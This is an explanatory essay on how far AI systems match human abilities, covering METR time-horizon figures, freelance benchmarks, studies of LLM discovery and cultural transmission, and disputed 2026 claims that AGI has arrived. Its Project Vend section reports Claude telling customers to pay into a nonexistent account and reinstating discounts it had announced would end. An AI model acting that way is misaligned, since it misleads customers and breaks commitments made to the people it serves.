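odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)ᵏ

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *H*, the odds of success are 1 to 1. The formula leaves out the AI's own working time. METR says that AI is typically several times faster than people at tasks it can do.

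In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. Its estimate the year before was 138 minutes, and the rise came mainly from a change in the set of tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would bring GPT-5 down to about 171 minutes.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be about 54 minutes. If *k* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth, or 13 minutes. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which would limit GPT-5 to tasks of about two minutes even if *k* is 1. These values of *k* are only illustrations, but they show how a model that can often do half a day's work may be dependable only for much shorter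 jobs.

This shortfall was partly due to random slips, which a second attempt could put right, and partly to a consistent inability to do certain tasks of quite ordinary length. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From three minutes to sixteen hours

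| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

These figures are from January 2026, before the correction. The next increases were larger. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least four times GPT-5's horizon, within a year of GPT-5's release.

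METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It expected 31 of the tasks to take people at least eight hours, but had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR's February 2026 progress report describes even this enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do. In a January note, one of the original METR study's main authors complains that many people overstate the precision of the figures.

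Successive doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress after GPT-4 look less impressive, but not the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which took place in a range where longer tasks are harder.

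A more important limit is that METR chose self-contained tasks, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, so that people and AI can both start without background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who knows the project. AI did worse on messier tasks, and also when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

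METR has since tried to cover such work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence on work that matters for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at those requiring judgement than at coding. In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared popular forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the real tasks AI could complete were far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that at OpenAI, the length of tasks it completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Naam is right that nobody should read the METR chart as a measure of office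 work, but METR had already said so.

### A shop run by Claude

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a longer and messier job. For about a month, the model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. It could search the web, and it could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window.

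Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop started with about $1,000 and lost more than a fifth of it. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind.

It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers worked there. When one of them pointed this out, Claude agreed and announced that the discounts would end. Within days it was offering them again. Forgetting may not fully explain this, because Claude could have written the new policy in its notes and consulted them. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, a fault that better memory alone would not fix.

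In a second phase, described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better software. They could see customer records and what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the compulsory checks, and much less to a second AI that was supposed to act as chief executive but approved most requests for lenient treatment. Since the models and the software changed together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

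The weights of these models were as fixed as before, so solving the shop's worst problems didn't require a model that learns on the job. Better instructions worked better than Patel's saxophone analogy would suggest. But people had to study the losses, work out their causes and write the new procedures, so the staff of Anthropic and Andon Labs did most of the learning from experience.

### Freelance projects

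The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests a wider range of work. Its 240 projects came from freelancers who had done them for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Each AI system received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

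The best system at the time, an agent called Manus, succeeded at six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded at four (1.7%). The most common complaint was poor quality, which affected nearly half of the submissions. About a third were incomplete, and more than a sixth contained damaged or unusable files.

The length of the projects can't explain such low scores. With a horizon of 214 minutes and *k* equal to 1, METR's curve would give GPT-5 about a 24% chance at a software task of 11.5 hours. Its success rate on these projects was less than a tenth of that, even though half of them were shorter than 11.5 hours. Many projects required the system to produce drawings, models or video and check that they looked right, and GPT-5 was weak at visual reasoning. The judges also compared each result with a professional's finished work, which is a higher standard than passing an automatic test.

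### Was memory the main obstacle?

A lack of lasting memory can't have contributed much to these failures, because each freelance project came with its own instructions and files and didn't depend on an earlier one. METR's tasks were also self-contained. In June 2025, Greenblatt argued against Patel that in most useful work, and certainly in programming without supervision, confusion and poor handling of tasks with many steps held AI back more than its inability to learn on the job did.

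The harness also seems to have mattered less than it did in ARC-AGI-3. When METR moved five models from its own software to another standard harness, using the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. o3's fall was probably real, since it scored significantly lower across the tasks with the new harness, as did the older GPT-4o. But on METR's enlarged set of tasks, the choice of harness made very little difference to the horizon of either Sonnet 4.5 or o3. Both harnesses were general-purpose, however, and the shop shows that software designed around the mistakes made in one job can have a much larger effect.

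The measured failures of 2025 came mostly from unreliable work, poor judgement and weak vision. But METR deliberately chose tasks that a newcomer could do, and the freelance projects were also jobs for outsiders, so these tests can't reveal much about the value of experience. Patel was complaining about the months after a newcomer has settled in, when a human editor keeps improving but a model with fixed weights doesn't. The hunters in Pinker's data didn't reach their best until about age 32, and a test lasting a day or two would have missed most of what they had learned.

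## Can chatbots add to human knowledge, alone or in groups?

A hunter at the peak of his skill has mostly caught up with what older hunters knew. Civilisation also needed people to improve on what they had inherited and teach the improvements to others. GPT-5 was trained on far more written knowledge than any person has learned, but some scholars think that anyone who expects this to make it good at improving knowledge and passing it on misunderstands what a chatbot is.

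### A library or a colleague?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argue that language models are a way for people to use what other people know. They compare the models with writing, print, libraries and markets. When the price of flour rises, a baker can adjust without knowing which harvest failed, because the price sums up what thousands of farmers and merchants know and leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model sums up text in a similar way. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is in effect borrowing from thousands of earlier applicants, and from the workers who rated the model's replies during training.

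Writing and markets would be useless if people only copied. People also observe a changing world, work out how it behaves, correct themselves when they get new evidence and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues think language models are fundamentally different and that making them larger won't change this. They expect the models to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new. They grant that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself, since human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human ability. Cosma Shalizi, another of the four, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" on his blog (CRS, 2025).

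This describes well where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, but scientists also get most of their knowledge from libraries, and a teacher can pass on a culture and still be an intelligent agent. The test of general intelligence in the civilisation sense is whether a chatbot can find out something that nobody has written down.

Some versions of the view leave little room for evidence. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to two researchers who took a model's appropriate answers as a sign that it had worked out the structure of a task. They object, among other things, that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. In August 2025, Farrell accepted in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* that the models had improved on various metrics. But his 2026 essay with Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, still calls it a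 category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. A system without motives can still discover something when somebody asks it to.

### Finding a new use and a hidden cause

Gopnik's own group has tested whether language models can innovate. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) asked 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults to choose a substitute for a missing tool. One question was how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but the teapot's round bottom can be traced. Children chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The language models of the time did almost as well as people when asked which object goes best with the missing tool, but much worse when asked to choose a substitute. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be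 enough for innovation.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpret the same results differently. GPT-4 scored 76% at choosing the substitute, about nine percentage points below the children. The children scored more than ten points below the adults, yet nobody concluded from this that children struggle to innovate.

Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 harder questions. In one, the task was to hammer in a nail without a hammer. The right choice was a saucepan, which is solid and flat, but the options also included a screwdriver, which belongs in the same toolbox as a hammer. A hundred British adults averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower than they did when it had to answer immediately, but 85% when the instructions made it assess each object first. So before GPT-5 came out, a chatbot could already match people at picking an unusual tool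 from a list. But an inventor has to think of the tool without a list, as whoever first used a knotted vine to find an armadillo did.

In another experiment, Gopnik's group tested whether learners could find a hidden cause. A machine lights up when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of those blocks is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine worked out which blocks mattered. Language models struggled to do the same when given a written record of what the children had tried and seen.

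This comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because they did not choose their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with adults. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified both objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched another person's tests.

This time the models could choose their own tests too. Four objects make 16 possible sets, and there were two possible rules, so a player began with 32 possible explanations. Each test showed only whether the machine switched on. Even if every test ruled out half the remaining explanations, a player would need five tests to get down to one, since 2⁵ = 32.

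| Found both the objects and the rule | Two objects needed together | One object enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

When GPT-5 solved the harder version, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the six best of them. It could therefore run a small experiment and learn something that was not in its training text, rather than only retrieve information. But the experimenters had designed a world with four objects and two rules, which left 32 possible answers. Nobody had narrowed the possible remedies in this way when Reimer's kayak veered off course.

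### What did AI discover in 2025?

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that discovers better computer programs. A person supplies a working program and another that scores it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes. Ordinary software then runs each new version, records its score and puts some of the best versions into the models' next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

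One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

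These were real additions to human knowledge, but a chatbot did not make them alone. The scoring program rejected bad suggestions, and the surrounding software stored good ones. DeepMind reported that the system did worse without its evolutionary procedure, and also with only a smaller language model, so the procedure and the larger model both contributed. People chose the problems and decided what would count as a better answer. The method needs a quick and reliable score. A program can count multiplications instantly, but it may take years to learn whether a new crop or law is an improvement.

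In most research, GPT-5 had less software around it and more help from scientists. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which the model produced new steps in ongoing research, in fields from mathematics to biology and materials science. They include four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked carefully. According to OpenAI, two mathematicians were stuck on the last step of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and GPT-5 suggested an idea that helped them finish. The 14 authors, half of whom worked at OpenAI, were looking for examples of fruitful collaboration. The cases show that GPT-5 could help experts make discoveries, but not how many useless suggestions the experts had to read for each good one.

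People who don't know the literature can easily mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of the OpenAI authors, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that he had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful work, and what one would expect from a new form of information retrieval.

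### Groups that agree on a name

A discovery changes a civilisation only if other people take it up. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models can form shared habits without a leader. Groups of 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen players each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points if they didn't. Each player could see only its own last five turns and was not told about the group.

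Two players who choose at random match one time in ten. Yet every group came to use a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference at the start. A large enough minority of players that always used a different letter could get the rest to switch.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the groups were simply reproducing published research on how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.

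Flint Ashery and colleagues' *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025) points out that this advice suits a game with one partner, which is how the models described their game. In a group, different pairs would match on different letters. If every player then kept to its first successful letter, the group would never agree. The players must therefore have kept adjusting to their partners' choices.

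The reply is convincing, but the game involved very little of what made human cooperation difficult. Nobody could gain by cheating. One letter was as good as another, so the groups had nothing to improve. Flint Ashery and colleagues used three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all older than GPT-5.

### Passing on what was learned

Cumulative culture requires successors to improve on what they inherit. Several studies report at least part of this in groups of language models. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented languages, some of which could be taught to weaker models that could not build them alone, much as the bees learned from a trained demonstrator how to open a box. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world extended one another's creations, provided that scarcity, limited memory and shared objects all pushed them to do so. But a tradition can become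 more elaborate without getting better, so scored tests are easier to interpret.

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had small language models solve mathematical and scientific problems together. The group kept a solution only if every other member approved it, then trained all its members on the solutions it kept. Average scores rose by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model. Removing the mutual checking lowered the group's average from 54.8% to 37.8%, more than removing any other part did. Removing the training lowered it to 45.5%. Ordinary chatbots could check one another's work, but doing so would not change their weights.

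Written advice can also pass on knowledge. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each artificial player had two lives in a video game and then left advice for the next. Over ten generations, the players mostly improved. In a couple of games they sometimes got worse, because a message could describe only one strategy and steer later players away from the alternative.

The most informative test so far is in Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player must discover that two of the lamps display the right settings for the dials, that one button starts a timed operation, and that the other completes it. A player earns up to five marks in each life. Each life starts from a different layout, so memorising a series of moves doesn't help, but the rules stay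 the same and fit into 300 characters. Models given the rules averaged at least 4.6 marks.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks when it knew nothing. Over the last four lives, it averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 as a single agent, so the notes helped a great deal, but less than memory did. With each of the six models Liu tested, eight generations got only about as far as one agent did in two and a half to four lives.

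Liu also worked out where the knowledge was lost, using the ten worlds in which Sol's chain had fallen furthest behind:

| What the agent knew about earlier lives | Average marks |
|---|---:|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through everything. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the one before lowered it by another 1.82. Some rules become clear only after several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which odd detail will matter later, so it leaves the detail out, and the next agent can't combine it with its own observations. Sol's notes kept 89% of the facts that the previous note had stated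 correctly, but supplied only 14% of those it had left out. Telling the writer to keep a careful list of what it had confirmed and ruled out made little difference.

The title is true of Liu's agents, but people often hand over things they don't understand. The students in the wheel experiment could do this because each inherited the actual arrangements and their speeds. Liu's agents had no object to leave behind, and copying moves would not have helped because the layouts changed. In the human experiment that inspired the study, chains of players who left messages learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, but they did not face new layouts each time.

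The six models in Liu's study all date from 2026. The two strongest lost 19% and 26% of what they could have gained from full memory, and the others lost between 30% and 48%, so there is little reason to expect GPT-5 would have done better. Software could have reduced GPT-5's loss by storing the full record, if the record fitted into its context window. But the chains that passed on notes did worse than one agent with a long memory, and those that passed on the full record did about as well as that agent, or slightly better with one model. Human culture is valuable because it accumulates more than anyone could work out in a lifetime, and none of these experiments clearly shows language models doing that.

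### If people stopped contributing

Suppose that in August 2025 people had stopped having ideas, noticing problems and making decisions, and had left all of that to the chatbots, but still carried out instructions and kept the electricity on. This is more revealing than supposing that people had stopped working too, because the power stations and data centres would then soon have failed, and the chatbots with them.

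The chatbots could have maintained much of the knowledge in books. GPT-5 could explain calculus, translate a manual, teach a beginner to program and repair many faults in software. It would have had more trouble with knowledge that people never wrote down. Pothos and Widdows point out that by the 1600s a scientist's works had come to mean his publications. Teachers passed on Hooke's mechanics and Leibniz's calculus as science, but not Hooke's gear-cutting machines or Leibniz's mine pumps. A chatbot's training text has a similar bias. It might include the theory of pumps but not the noise that an experienced mechanic recognises as a sign that a particular pump is about to fail.

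Some fields could even have advanced. A system like AlphaEvolve can keep improving programs as long as it has problems and a way to score the answers, and a harness like the one that raised GPT-5's Olympiad results can keep producing proofs. Chatbots could also have proposed new problems. But in the successful cases of 2025, people decided which problems were worth solving and what to do with the solutions.

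Keeping knowledge up to date would have been much harder. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, studies what happens when each generation of models learns partly from text that the previous generation wrote. The share of facts that the models still have right eventually settles at:

share = *φ* ÷ [1 − (1 − *φ*) × *σ* × (1 − *u*)]

Here *φ* is the share of facts that new human writing supplies in each generation, *σ* is the chance that copying preserves a fact, and *u* is the chance that the fact changes. Suppose copying is perfect and 5% of facts change in each generation. If people supply a tenth of the facts each time, the share of facts the models have right settles at 69%. If people supply none, that share falls to 54% after 12 generations and eventually to zero.

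Le tested both kinds of loss on small models. A very simple word-prediction model, trained again and again on its own output, lost four fifths of its rarer words in 12 generations. With 10% fresh human text it kept about half, and when the training text included everything from earlier generations it kept them all. Libraries could therefore prevent much of the forgetting, but they couldn't stop knowledge from going out of date, because an archive from 2025 wouldn't show that a river had later changed course or that a pest had become resistant to a poison. Le's largest model had 125 million weights, far fewer than GPT-5, so larger models may lose knowledge at different rates, but they can't learn about later changes from old text either.

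GPT-5 was good at experiments with the four-object machine, so it could have collected some new facts by telling people what to measure. But it would have had to do this for years, across thousands of subjects, and act on the results. The evidence from long jobs is discouraging. Claude's shop recovered only after people had studied its mistakes and rewritten its procedures. In the thought experiment, only other chatbots could correct a chatbot's mistakes this way. Different models can catch some of one another's errors, as Zhuang's did, but copies of the same model would tend to miss the same ones.

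The chatbots would also have needed successors, and as of 2025 nobody had shown that a group of chatbots could train its own replacements, as human communities do. OpenAI's staff, not GPT-5, gathered the data, designed the training and decided whether the next model was good enough to release.

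## Why are claims of human-level AI so often disputed?

Chess programs improved for decades, and nobody can name the day they reached human level. In 1967 Mac Hack beat an amateur in a tournament. Belle became a master in 1983, and Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. By then the best programs could beat nearly everyone who knew the rules, but not the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He won a match against IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the next one in 1997. As Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, machines had passed human level by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

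People usually pick the 1997 match as the turning point, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three. If they had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have had an even chance of winning at least two of the three games that weren't draws. The argument ended because programs kept improving. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which predict results like this:

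expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. A player level with the opponent should score 50%, one 200 points behind 24%, and one 800 points behind 1%. Once programs were hundreds of points ahead of every human, it hardly mattered which match had been the turning point. Although the boundary was vague, today's programs are clearly past it, and Mac Hack clearly was not.

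In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Unlike chess, general intelligence has no agreed measure. A win at chess counts however the player achieved it, so a program that keeps winning must eventually end the argument. If a machine's abilities are uneven, however, further progress at mathematics won't settle how much its missing memory matters. The argument would end if machines became better than people at practically everything, but they might achieve a great deal before then without ending it.

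### What people disagree about

People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level often mean different things by the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert forecasts for two milestones that sound almost alike. The median date by which machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the experts put the chance at 50% only by 2116, 69 years later.

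People who agree on what "human-level AI" means may still compare the machine with different humans. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 57.2% of them right with the help of tools. That is far above the average adult, who would know hardly any of the answers, and probably above any single expert, who would do badly in most subjects outside her own. It is well below the specialists as a group, who could presumably answer nearly everything. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to make the choice of comparison explicit in 2023 by dividing AGI into levels. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, and an "expert" system does at least as well as the top tenth.

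Test conditions can also cause disputes. Kasparov complained in 1997 that he couldn't study Deep Blue's recent games, whereas its team had all of his. The team could also adjust the program between games, and IBM refused him a rematch. Someone could accept the score and still doubt that it showed which player was better. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem because they come from different harnesses.

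A fair test can still give a poor idea of ability. Kasparov resigned the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, so he looked weaker than he was. Developers can also inflate a model's rating by privately testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites evidence that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. If a company tests ten equally good versions and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high.

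Finally, people may disagree about the facts. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians can check the proof without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. As AGI Society points out, it matters which system did the work. OpenAI credited the proof to an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found it.

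### Dropping the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. Both sides stop using the disputed word and try to say what they still disagree about. If they find nothing, the dispute was verbal; otherwise, they can argue about the remaining disagreement instead.

We can try this on a disagreement that Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before it was fashionable, says that today's machines don't qualify. If we drop the term "AGI", Agüera y Arcas is saying that the early models could do many things they had not been directly trained to do, although they were barely articulate. Bach is saying that a truly intelligent system could learn much more from much less text. Both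 claims could be true, so this part of the dispute is mostly verbal.

They may also disagree about what machines will be able to do, and experience can settle that disagreement. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language is a special skill, because predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a machine that masters it can go on to do many other things. It can use other software where it is weak. Someone who was happy to call the early models AGI could still doubt that this approach will produce a machine that can learn a trade over several years.

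Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar approach in their supplement, usually avoiding both "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" and spelling out either idea when they need it. But Chalmers's test can't establish which meaning people should adopt. Verbal disputes can also still matter, because how a law or contract applies may depend on one word.

### Raising and lowering the standard

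In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong by examining some 200 million positions a second.

Musser says that after successes like this, the field used to redraw the boundary to keep humans and machines apart. Chen and colleagues, who argue that AI already has general intelligence, think sceptics still do this. The complaint is sometimes fair, but Deep Blue gave people a good reason to stop using chess as a test. They had believed that chess required general intelligence because the people who played it well had general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough. Critics who drop a test for that kind of reason have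 learned something, but those who drop it only because a machine has passed it will probably drop the next one too.

Promoters can lower the standard for human-level AI in order to announce a success. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most paid work, which is a demanding standard and at least roughly measurable. Siegler quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at Astra's launch, and no one can fail to meet a standard that vague. But a more relaxed standard isn't always a response to success. Agüera y Arcas already thought in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and he gives much the same reason now.

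People have also come to use the term AGI for a higher level of ability. When Ben Goertzel and others took up the idea during a low point for AI research in the 1990s, they expected machines to reach the human level and then pass it. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. He treats breadth of ability as separate from its level, and considers the first language models broad but poor at most things.

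Disputes over human-level AI are easier to settle if people commit to a test beforehand. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published a bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. People can object that the list is too hard, but neither man can easily change it after seeing the results.

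### Human habits of judgement

People know the human mind best and tend to expect other minds to work the same way. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and some people who lose the use of words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. This could lead people to infer that a language model, having only the language faculty, can't reason. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, so the structure of our brains is a poor guide to them.

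Some comparisons with people are fair, however. Building a civilisation required people to learn from little evidence, so Bach's complaint about data is relevant, even if it might sound like prejudice.

Fluent text can mislead people in the opposite direction. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months. After exchanging a few messages with it, she still asked him to leave the room. The linguist Emily Bender has argued that readers can't help looking for an intention behind fluent sentences, and so credit a machine with meaning they supplied themselves.

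In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the people. It handles the small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with any object, so it has no useful advice.

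The octopus story is a good warning against judging a mind by small talk, but it has been a poor prediction about chatbots. Those of 2025 could give sensible advice about sticks and bears. They had learned from millions of people describing how things work, while the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. Bender could still say that a chatbot doesn't know what a stick is, but if its advice works as well as a person's, that objection no longer predicts any failure.

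### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he told journalists Astra qualified, and gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. In an interview with Stratechery recorded before the launch, he was less definite, saying that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

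Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". In the post, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes, he also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more would follow. According to Fortune (2026), he had deleted an earlier version that put the number used for training at 300,000.

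Huang had made a similar announcement in March, when he also said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Between the two announcements he dismissed the term "AGI" as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. If the term is meaningless, it is hard to see how Astra could show that AGI has arrived.

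Marcus answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since Nvidia sells AI processors, but that doesn't make his statement false. The more serious fault is that Huang named no test, so nobody could check his claim.

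Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the standard as well. Marcus had helped to write the ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in replying to Huang he used the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge is partly right, because a Nobel-level discovery is far beyond the abilities of a well-educated adult, which is the standard in that definition. But he didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, because he had published them about ten months before the definition appeared.

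On 10 September the AGI Society, whose field had used the term long before the companies did, published its own comparison. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. The coffee test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Another test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. For Turing's imitation game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

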